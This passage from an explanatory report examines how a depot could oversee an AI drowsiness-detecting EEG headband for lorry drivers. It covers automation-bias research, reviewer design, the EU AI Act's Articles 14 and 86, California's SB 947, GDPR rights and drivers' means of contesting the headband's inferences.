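| Passes the test and drives on | 3.6 | 41.6 | 45.2 |
| All alerts | 18 | 49 | 67 |

If the supervisor stood down every flagged driver, he would be right 27% of the time. If he stands down only those who fail the test, he is right about 66% of the time, and about 42 rested drivers avoid a needless break. But 3.6 of the 18 drowsy drivers pass and keep driving. A driver who passes still has an 8% chance of being drowsy, four times the usual 2%. If the depot considers a phone call worthwhile when that chance is above 5%, the supervisor should call the driver again a little later.

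This gain depends on the two tests making independent errors. An eyelid camera would be a poor second test, because a driver who is resting her eyes can trigger false alerts from both the camera and the headband. If the second test wrongly confirmed half of the 49 false alerts instead of 15%, only 37% of stand-downs would be right.

### How often reviewers accept wrong outputs

Even a reviewer with good evidence may side with the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathology experts, who first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 AI-supported assessments, the experts crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but this is a share of all 560 assessments, including those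 in which the AI was right. The experts therefore accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice.

The simulation study *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists correct AI estimates of breast cancer risk in 150 assessments and deliberately wrong ones in another 150. The trainees chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments with correct estimates and 67.3% of those with wrong ones. Early-stage trainees did markedly worse with wrong estimates, while advanced trainees did about as well with either.

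The biggest effect comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest estimate available. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

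People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice.

Which mistake is more likely at the depot depends on how accurate the headband's alerts have been. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system has been reliable, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else. A supervisor who finds that three in four alerts are wrong will probably start ignoring them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which an employer can partly control.

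### Before, during or after the effect

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for human overseers. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It recommends combining these roles according to the stakes.

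At the depot, a buzzer in the cab can sound without anyone's approval, because a delay could be fatal and a needless buzz does little harm. An enforced break should wait for the call and the reaction test. Nobody should put the word "drowsy" in a personnel file before a fuller review. A manager should also review the monthly totals that the depot plots to watch for drift.

Reviewing a decision afterwards is appropriate only when the depot can undo its effects. The depot can end a needless break early, but reinstating a driver months after her dismissal will not undo the rent payments she missed. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* similarly calls for stronger testing and human oversight where a deployment is difficult to reverse. Closed-loop devices, which act without waiting for a person, need other arrangements.

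The depot must also decide what happens when nobody reviews an alert in time. If the software marks it as confirmed after ten minutes, there is no human review on a busy night. An unreviewed alert should lapse and leave no entry in the driver's record.

### Who reviews, and what they see first

The transport manager's knowledge of the drivers would help him as a reviewer, but if his bonus depends on punctual deliveries, he has a reason to let a drowsy driver carry on. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, and give the example of a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct the AI's unfairness to others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) begins its oversight framework with a written description of the task's goals and risks. The depot's description should count both needlessly standing down a driver and missing a drowsy one as failures.

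Experience helps reviewers, but not reliably. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior doctors gain most from correct AI advice and are also the most susceptible to wrong advice. In its own test on collapsed lungs, however, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with the AI's help, so they had been missing such cases despite their experience. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI advice, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

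The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence matters because people anchor on the first answer they see. Green favours having reviewers form a view before they see the AI's output, as do Sterz and colleagues. This helps reviewers resist bad advice, but it can also lead them to disregard good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), an experiment on AI ratings of teaching videos, experts revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's in only 21% of 312 cases with planted errors and 17% of 960 cases where the AI was correct.

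A supervisor who phones because of an alert already knows that the headband flagged the driver. The depot can avoid this by giving him a call list that mixes flagged drivers with randomly chosen unflagged ones. He records how each driver sounds and how she did on the reaction test before he sees whether the headband flagged her. The extra calls take time, but they also serve as the random check on unflagged drivers that the depot needs anyway.

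The reviewer also needs to know how good the recording was. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports that when 20 operators used AI-assisted ultrasound on the same five patients, the software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' biopsy recommendations did not improve with its help (69.8% correct before, 69.2% after). The quality of recordings from a headband that a driver puts on in the dark may vary just as much.

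### Time, authority and protection

If a call and a reaction test take six minutes per alert, the 67 alerts will take a supervisor 6.7 hours. A depot that runs 1,000 checks a day therefore needs an almost full-time reviewer, and if it doesn't pay for one, the reviews will get shorter. In the pathology experiment, time pressure seemed to make errors larger when experts gave in to wrong advice, though it did not make them give in more often.

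Authority means that the supervisor's decision takes effect without a manager's permission. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Taking away someone's real options may therefore also make them feel less involved in the result.

Paperwork can undermine this authority. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding. The depot should ask for the same one-line reason whether the supervisor accepts an alert or rejects it.

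The supervisor also needs protection when he is wrong. If he clears a driver who passed the reaction test and she crashes an hour later, managers will be tempted to punish him. If they do, every other supervisor will stand down every flagged driver, and the review will stop working. The depot should judge him on the evidence he had at the time, and should promise this in writing before the first alert.

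Review work should also be bearable. A supervisor who does nothing but clear false alerts for eight hours has neither stimulating tasks nor autonomy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, recommends giving reviewers both.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

In the EU, Article 14 sets the oversight requirements for high-risk systems. The following table applies the provisions in the European Commission's *Article 14* to the headband.

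| Provision | What it requires | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | The screen lets the supervisor question and dismiss an alert |
| 14(2) | Oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | The provider plans for managers who will want to use alerts for discipline |
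| 14(3) | Measures in proportion to the risk, autonomy and context, which the provider builds in or identifies for the deployer | The provider builds in a "no reading" result and specifies a second test |
| 14(4)(a) | Reviewers can understand the system's capacities and limits and spot anomalies | The supervisor knows that 27% of alerts are right |
| 14(4)(b) | Reviewers can remain aware of automation bias | Training includes convincing false alerts |
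| 14(4)(c) | Reviewers can interpret the output correctly | He reads "drowsy" as a resemblance between recordings |
| 14(4)(d) | Reviewers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can cancel an alert and the break that followed |
| 14(4)(e) | Reviewers can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | He can turn off the headband's alerts without affecting the lorry |
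| 14(5) | Two qualified people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Does not apply |

Most of these duties fall on the provider, who must supply a system that makes such oversight possible. The measures in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that some don't suit its product. Article 26(2) requires the depot, as the deployer, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

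The article has important gaps. It calls for reviewers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy, because research cited by Green found that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions understanding the output but not the input, which for a headband includes recording quality. The article does not expressly require independent evidence, a minimum time for each review or protection for a reviewer who disagrees. It is also unclear how an inspector would recognise a failure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that defining when oversight is "effective" remains a challenge.

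### California's SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a similar bill. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the bill and that the Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

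The enacted text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) covers decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee. Section 1522(b)(1) forbids an employer to rely "solely" on an automated decision system. Under section 1522(b)(2), an employer that "primarily relies upon" the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. The definition of an automated decision system includes software that produces a classification to assist human judgement, so software that labels an employee "drowsy" qualifies once the label is used in a disciplinary decision.

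The standard for corroboration is low. The reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system) or other relevant information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or witness interviews. A manager could therefore declare the alert corroborated without any new evidence that the driver was drowsy. He could point to the slow rhythms in the same thirty seconds of EEG, or cite a personnel file that contains only earlier alerts from the same headband.

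Some summaries make the law sound stricter than it is. The National Law Review describes a reviewer who must "independently corroborate" the output, but section 1522 doesn't require independence. The sponsors may have wanted it at first. Senator Jerry McNerney's office announced a bill that would require "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, but mentioned only "verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*.

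The trigger is also open to dispute because the act does not define "primarily", so an employer could claim that the alert was one factor among several. Section 1526.1(c) makes this harder by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. An employer who keeps no record of the review will struggle to show either. The act does not specify the reviewer's training, time or authority. A union agreement that meets certain conditions can also waive the act's protections.

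The ban in AB 1883 still applies to brain data, since section 1522(a)(1) of SB 947 prohibits employers from using an automated system to violate other employment laws. SB 947 is more relevant to camera-based drowsiness alerts, which AB 1883 does not cover.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that they can. He examined 41 policies, which variously restricted "solely" automated decisions, stressed human discretion or required meaningful human input. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. Reviewers struggle to tell good outputs from bad ones, and often override the good ones. Judges in several US jurisdictions, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white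 defendants with the same risk score.

He also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. The promise of a human check makes a bad algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and shifts the blame from the leaders who bought the algorithm to the employee who used it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A depot could likewise blame a supervisor who confirms a false alert, even though 73% of the headband's alerts are false.

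Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that operators have caught errors in some settings. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues think human oversight shouldn't be dismissed before anyone has defined what would make it effective.

A better reply, at least for the headband, is that much of Green's evidence concerns people who had to judge whether an algorithm's prediction was right, which he notes is harder than making the prediction oneself. A supervisor with a reaction test doesn't have to make that judgment. Acting on the test result raises the share of correct stand-downs from 27% to 66%, even if the supervisor has no insight into the headband. Green's doubts still apply to whether the supervisor will run the test on a busy night and believe the result when it contradicts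 the alert.

The point about legitimacy is harder to answer. Green notes that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust use of an algorithm acceptable, and might make that use harder to oppose.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing and run experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, to show that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. A private depot has no equivalent approval process, but it could present its evidence to the drivers' representatives. The requirement for evidence is easy to apply to a depot, because testing a few supervisors costs little compared with buying headbands for a fleet.

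### Testing the reviewers

Before the headband goes live, a depot can test how its alerts affect supervisors by having them judge the same recorded calls and reaction tests once with the alerts and once without. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart so that they would not remember their first answers. Half of the scans came with at least one false finding from the AI.

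After launch, the depot can slip known errors into the normal workload:

1. It collects past checks for which other evidence settled whether the driver was drowsy.
2. It turns 60 checks on rested drivers into false alerts and mixes them with 60 correct alerts.
3. Supervisors review these cases, with the recorded call and test result, alongside real ones. They know that the depot runs such tests, but not which cases are planted.
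4. The software stops planted cases before they can affect a driver or her record.
5. The depot counts an error as caught only if the supervisor's final decision was to reject the alert.

Suppose the supervisors catch 24 of the 60 false alerts. Their detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 53%. The depot can rule out a rate of 80%, but can't tell whether its supervisors catch a third of false alerts or half. It would need to plant about 370 false alerts to narrow the interval to five points either way. The test also can't measure individual supervisors precisely, since one who catches four out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%.

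The test includes correct alerts because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. If the team rejects 24 of the 60 errors and 24 of the 60 correct alerts, it is rejecting 40% of both kinds and its review adds nothing. The experts in *EduPanel* did better, catching 44% of planted errors and wrongly objecting to 10% of correct outputs. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a test that plants only glaring mistakes will overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

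Planting errors also helps with the legal problem of proving automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this bias is hard to prove because the unbiased decision may be unknown, and that expert testimony is the only viable method for now. With a planted error, the depot knows the right answer in advance. Planting errors cannot settle disputes about fairness, where there may be no agreed answer.

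Many organisations track the override rate instead, because the software records it automatically. Green reports that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a supervisor may agree often because the system is good, and a high override rate doesn't prove that the review is sound either. Suppose one supervisor rejects only the 49 false alerts out of 67, while a colleague rejects 49 of the 67 at random. Both have an override rate of 73%, but the colleague has sent about 13 of the 18 drowsy drivers back onto the road.

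*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the reviewer's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Where the truth later becomes known, the depot can count how often the alert changed a right judgement to a wrong one and how often it changed a wrong judgement to a right one. In the pathology experiment those counts were 38 and 29, so on that threshold the experts would have done slightly better without the AI.

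## Giving people a working way to contest an inference

In the planted-error example, supervisors caught 24 of 60 false alerts and confirmed the other 36. If those 36 had been real errors rather than planted ones, only the drivers would have been left to correct them. Suppose a driver gets three alerts in a month, her supervisor confirms them, and the depot takes her off the better-paid night routes, breaking the promise in its notice. The evidence she needs to contest the decision depends on which part of the depot's reasoning was wrong.

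### Four grounds of challenge

| Ground | What she might say | Evidence she needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recording was bad | "The band had slipped" | Raw signal, electrode contact readings, the stretches the software discarded | Provider, often on its own servers |
| The inference is wrong | "I was resting my eyes" | Reaction test and phone call from that time, error rates for people like her, her medicines | Depot, provider and driver |
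| The inference is irrelevant to the decision | "I was parked" | Vehicle log, the stated purpose of the monitoring | Depot |
| The decision is unfair even if the inference is right | "You gave me two shifts in a row" | Rota, treatment of other drivers, the depot's written promises | Depot |

The only parts of this evidence she holds are her memory and her medical history. An appeal form with the single question "Was the alert wrong?" also gives her no place to raise the last two grounds.

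The remedies differ too. If the recording was bad, the depot treats the check as missing data. If the inference is wrong, the depot corrects the label. An irrelevant alert can stay in the safety log, but the depot has to reverse the decision that relied on it. On the fourth ground, the alert may be accurate, and the depot has to fix its rota. The driver can win on either of the last two grounds without arguing about her brain, and that is usually quicker because, for example, a vehicle log can show in a minute whether the lorry was parked.

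The third ground is harder to use when one inference feeds another. *Knowing the Mind from Brain Data* warns that errors can compound when people apply several models in sequence, which could harm minority groups that the data under-represent. If the depot's software turns alerts into an accident-risk score, the driver has to contest the score as well, because correcting "drowsy" doesn't change "high risk" until someone recalculates it.

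### From notice to correction

The driver first has to know there is something to contest. Before an alert has consequences for her, the depot should tell her the time of the alert, its exact label, what the depot intends to do and why, and how to object. A general statement that the depot uses AI would not help her.

She then needs the records, including those that look unremarkable, such as the number of checks. If the headband checked her 60 times that month, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about three alerts even if she was never drowsy. She also needs help, since most drivers can't interpret thirty seconds of EEG. The depot should let her pass the recording to an expert or representative, and the provider should rerun the analysis on request. If leaving out one loose electrode lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.58, below the threshold of 0.7, she has a good case on the first ground.

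Lasting consequences should wait until someone has decided the challenge. Some employers act at once. According to CalMatters, a Chinese power company has reportedly sent workers home, or removed them from critical posts, after warnings from sensors in their hats. Safety can justify an immediate break, as it justified the phone call, but it can't justify a pay cut. If the depot fears for her safety at night, it can move her to day routes and keep paying the night rate until the challenge ends. A depot that refuses to do this probably has motives other than safety.

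A retest can show whether the headband tends to misread her, though not whether she was drowsy at 14:10 last Tuesday, because drowsiness passes. Suppose she wears it for 40 checks spread over several days, each just after she has passed a reaction test. At the advertised specificity, about two checks would produce alerts. If nine do, her false-alarm rate is probably much nearer 22.5% than 5%. At that higher rate, with the other figures unchanged, only about 8% of alerts about her would be right, compared with 27% across the depot, so the headband can be nearly worthless for her even if it is worth using for her colleagues.

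The person who decides the challenge should not be the supervisor who confirmed the alerts, or anyone who reports to him. That person should look at the evidence before reading the supervisor's conclusion, and needs the power to restore both her routes and her lost pay. The written reasons should deal with each ground she raised, because a reply such as "We have reviewed your case and stand by the result" gives her nothing to answer.

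If she wins, every copy of the "drowsy" label has to be corrected. By then, copies may be in her personnel file, the monthly totals and an insurer's records. The provider may also have used the label to train the next version of the model, which would make similar mistakes more likely. The depot should also undo any extra monitoring. If it responded to the first alerts by checking her three times as often, she would now get about nine false alerts a month on average, which would seem to confirm the depot's concern. *Knowing the Mind from Brain Data* warns of the same kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

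None of this will work if drivers are afraid to object. A manager can usually punish a driver without dismissing her, by giving her bad shifts. For, say, six months after a challenge, the depot should have someone outside her line of management check any unfavourable change to her shifts, pay or duties. Losing an honest challenge should not count against her.

### The records that make a challenge possible

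The depot has to keep these records from the first day, because it can't recreate them once a driver objects:

- the raw and cleaned signal for the alert and a few minutes on either side, with contact readings and discarded stretches
- the score, the threshold and the exact words on the screen
- the headset, the software and model versions, and the date of the last test
- the number of checks on that driver, including those with no reading
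- what the reviewer saw, in what order, what other evidence he gathered, and his reason
- what the depot did as a result, and everyone who received the label
- any challenge, its outcome and the date on which each copy changed

Horiuchi wants each score kept with a record of the task, the calibration and the person's cooperation. The record would also include any visible resistance, the intended setting and later changes in use. For instance, a calibration from a clinic should not count as valid for screening job applicants until someone has tested it in that setting.

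The provider holds much of the first three items and may refuse to release it. In Horiuchi's scheme, whoever has control is responsible, and a contract cannot remove that responsibility. Until legislators adopt something similar, the depot should include a right of access to the signal in the purchase contract, because it will have little leverage after it has paid.

Keeping raw brain recordings so that people can challenge inferences is intrusive, and a hacker or a curious manager could misuse them. But deleting everything at midnight would leave each driver with a label and no way to challenge it. A reasonable compromise is to quickly delete signals from unremarkable checks and keep any signal that led to a consequential alert until the time for objecting has passed. Only people handling the challenge should have access to it. The driver should also be able to ask for earlier deletion,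 once someone has warned her that she would be giving up evidence.

### When the device contradicts the person

The hardest disputes are on the second ground. The headband's output is "drowsy", the driver says she felt wide awake, and nobody gathered other evidence at the time.

Philosophers call the special standing of such a statement first-person authority. In *There's Something About Authority*, Doyle argues that when someone states her own current conscious mental state, her statement is presumed true, and that anyone who wants to defeat this presumption must be able to explain how she came to be mistaken. An alert alone would therefore not be enough for the depot to overrule her. The depot would need an explanation of her mistake, for instance that she had been awake for nineteen hours and that people in that condition often fail to notice how tired they are.

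In *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, Barz replies that neither Doyle's account nor Winokur's rival account is both correct and philosophically significant, and he considers the search for an adequate account unresolved. *Brainreading of perceptual experiences* raises a different challenge, that a scientist with a good enough scanner might know what you are seeing as well as you do, or better.

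There is also much evidence that people misread themselves. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers mislead people about which option they picked, and many then justify a choice they never made. Using a brain-computer interface, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) found in *People confabulate with high confidence* that people are confident in these invented reasons when a decision had little internal support. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* cites work by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggesting that people can be mistaken even about the intensity and character of their current experience.

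The choice-blindness studies concern the reasons people give for their decisions, so they are most relevant to an inference about why a driver braked late and less relevant to one about whether she felt anxious. She has no special authority about a capacity such as her reaction speed, and a test is better evidence of it than either her own account or the headband's reading.

Intended speech is at the other end. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* describes work by Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong on devices that turn brain activity into words for people who can't speak. One type reads motor signals tied closely to a deliberate attempt to speak. If such a device produces "no" and the patient indicates she meant "yes", her correction should normally prevail, because the device's purpose is to convey what she means.

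The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) defines introspection as a way of learning about one's ongoing or very recent mental states. A driver who describes three months later how she felt is relying on memory, which is fallible. Her supervisor should therefore ask during the phone call how she feels and write down her answer in her own words.

If the developers labelled the training recordings with volunteers' sleepiness ratings, the model learned to predict what people would say about themselves. Its output then can't be treated as generally more reliable than self-reports, and when it contradicts the driver's own account, the prediction may simply have failed. The depot can reply that the driver has a reason to lie and the volunteers had none. That is a fair point about her honesty, but it doesn't make the headband a more accurate measure of how she felt.

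How much her denial should count depends on how often drowsy drivers would also deny being drowsy. Suppose 95% of alert drivers say they feel fine when asked, and so do 60% of drowsy ones. Among the 67 alerts, that gives about 47 denials from alert drivers and 11 from drowsy ones, so a denial lowers the chance that she was drowsy from 27% to 19%. If her job is at stake and 90% of drowsy drivers would deny it, the chance falls only to 26%, which makes her denial almost worthless as evidence. The alert is probably wrong in both cases.

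### Who should have to prove what

Even people who put no trust in self-reports have reason, given these figures, to place the burden of proof on the deployer. If the depot had to show that she was more likely drowsy than not, an alert alone would not be enough, because it puts the probability at only 27%. An alert followed by a failed reaction test would be enough, at 66%. Under the first assumption above, her denial would lower that to about 55%, which would still meet the standard. Depots would therefore have a reason to gather independent evidence.

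Practical reasons support the same conclusion. The depot chose the headband and benefits from it, and the depot and the provider together hold most of the evidence. Doyle's presumption is a further reason, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Horiuchi proposes a general duty to justify an inference or exclude it. In his strictest tier, he would also require an institution to justify its reliance once someone has identified a material error, or a mismatch between the conditions in which the system was calibrated and those in which it is being used.

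A depot that gathers nothing when the alert comes up could not meet the burden, because drowsiness leaves no trace and every driver could deny it and win. But a reaction test on the driver's phone takes a few minutes, and if the depot skips it, there is no obvious reason for the driver to bear the consequences.

The safety objection is more serious. A rule that protects drivers from false labels may keep a dangerous driver on the road. The deployer's burden of proof should therefore grow with the consequence of the decision, as the threshold for acting on an alert does. If someone has an accident because a supervisor was waiting for proof, the fault lies in the rule's design, not in giving the deployer the burden.

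Critics can also object that employers will stop using the devices if they must defend each inference, and some will. That would be a loss where the devices prevent accidents, but employers who use them only to prompt phone calls have few inferences to defend.

The driver should still have to say which ground she relies on and give the facts that only she knows, such as a new medicine. The depot should then have to prove that the recording was usable, that the inference was sound and that it mattered to the decision. She should be able to give medical facts to a doctor instead of to her manager. Otherwise, she would give up more privacy to win the challenge than she did by wearing the headband.

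### Access, explanation and challenge under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the driver to a copy of her personal data, including the recording if the depot or provider has kept it and can link it to her. It also entitles her to know who has received the data. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 19 requires the organisation to pass corrections on to recipients unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If she disputes the accuracy of data, Article 18 requires the organisation to restrict its use of them, which is close to a pause, while it checks them.

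A date of birth is easier to correct than an inference. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data, but that a candidate can't use the right of correction to change her answers afterwards. Whether data are accurate depends on why they were collected, so a depot could argue that "drowsy" accurately records what the headband's software produced, whatever the driver's state was. But people who read the entry will take it as a claim about the driver, and its accuracy should be judged on that basis.

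Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If the alerts count as health data, the decision is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law based on substantial public interest. A phone call is too minor for the article to apply, but losing the night routes may be significant enough.

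A supervisor who clicks "confirm" doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. Horiuchi cites guidance, endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, under which token review is not enough. The reviewer needs authority and competence, and must consider the relevant data. But if a depot's supervisors really do review the alerts, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the driver loses her Article 22 right to contest it. She then depends on the depot choosing to offer her a way to challenge the decision.

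The 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling makes the article harder to avoid when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculated scores while banks made the lending decisions. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. If a depot drew strongly on a headband provider's label to end someone's employment, the provider might similarly be making the decision. This would extend the ruling, though, and the comparison is a poor fit if the provider only processes data on the depot's instructions.

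#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles what kind of explanation a person can demand about a solely automated decision. A mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrets prevented it from saying more. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

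The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The main purpose of the explanation is to let her express her view and contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

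This type of explanation works well for credit, where a person can check and perhaps dispute a statement like "With €300 more income a month you would have passed." The driver can't do that if she is told "With weaker slow rhythms there would have been no alert", because she cannot tell whether her slow rhythms came from sleepiness, a medicine or a loose electrode. For brain data, a useful explanation of this type would vary the possible causes of error, as the rerun without the loose electrode does.

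CK was refused even though her credit was good on paper. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she can have the profile the operator relied on, along with an explanation of why it differed from the one she received. A driver should therefore ask for the score from that afternoon, because a new calculation with this month's software could produce a different one.

The Court held that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian provision that normally excluded access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. A headband provider therefore can't refuse a request merely by calling its threshold confidential.

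CK's case also shows how slow enforcement can be. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had infringed her right. That decision became final, but she was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. A driver who went that long without her night pay would probably have found another job.

#### Changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite the opening of Article 22. The new text would state that solely automated decisions are allowed under the three existing exceptions, and that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The right to contest would remain. The present wording applies unless legislators adopt the proposal, which is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026.

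The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits for sensitive data. People keep the right to be informed, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a decision with only token human review still counts as solely automated.

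### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills a gap in the GDPR, whose safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply when a human has genuinely reviewed the decision. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if a human reviewed it. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

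Article 86 does not cover medical devices as such. A seizure detector that is high-risk only because it is a regulated product falls under Annex I, and a patient would be covered only if the use also appeared in Annex III, as emergency triage does. The article also requires only an explanation, not a fresh decision, a retest or a correction.

The starting date of the right in Article 86 is open to argument. The article sets no date of its own, which suggests that the right applies from 2 August 2026. But the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses begin only in December 2027, and an employer could claim that until then no system counts as high-risk, so the right does not apply.

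### Two proposals for a stronger right

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law gives people much more control over the data they provide than over what others infer from those data. Their proposed remedy covers high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could afterwards challenge the inference as unreasonable.

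The word "drowsy" in a personnel file fits that description fairly well. The proposal also covers three of the four grounds, since an employer would have to defend its evidence, the inference and its relevance. Contesting a decision that was unfair for some other reason would require another rule.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban focus on procedure in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They argue for a right to contest AI decisions in the United States, and compare existing systems for handling disputes on two scales. One runs from precise rules to open standards, and the other from pure procedure to rights over the substance of the decision. Article 22 is an open standard because it gives a right to "contest" without setting a deadline or describing the process. American credit-card law is closer to a precise rule, because a card issuer must acknowledge a billing dispute within 30 days,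 normally resolve it within 90, and not collect the disputed sum in the meantime.

The driver needs something from both proposals. Without a standard for reasonable inferences, the depot can follow every step and still reject her challenge because the screen showed "drowsy". A right to reasonable inferences is also of little use if the depot can take a year to consider her challenge. A depot could adopt the credit-card deadlines without waiting for legislation.

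### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency has written rules for larger businesses that use automated decision-making for significant decisions about employment, lending, housing, education or healthcare. CalMatters notes that the rules cover systems that use brain data. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must give notice before they use an automated system, explain on request how it produced a result about someone, and in many cases let people opt out.

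A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Under separate exceptions for hiring and for allocating work or pay, the business need only use the system solely for that purpose and ensure that it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Taking a driver off the night routes is an allocation of work, so she might have neither an opt-out nor an appeal under these rules.

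The rules also share Article 22's weakness. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, but not decisions in which a person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. AB 1883 will usually matter more for brain data at work, because it bans collecting the data for a purpose such as pay. SB 947 separately covers discipline and dismissal.

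### Chile's ruling against Emotiv

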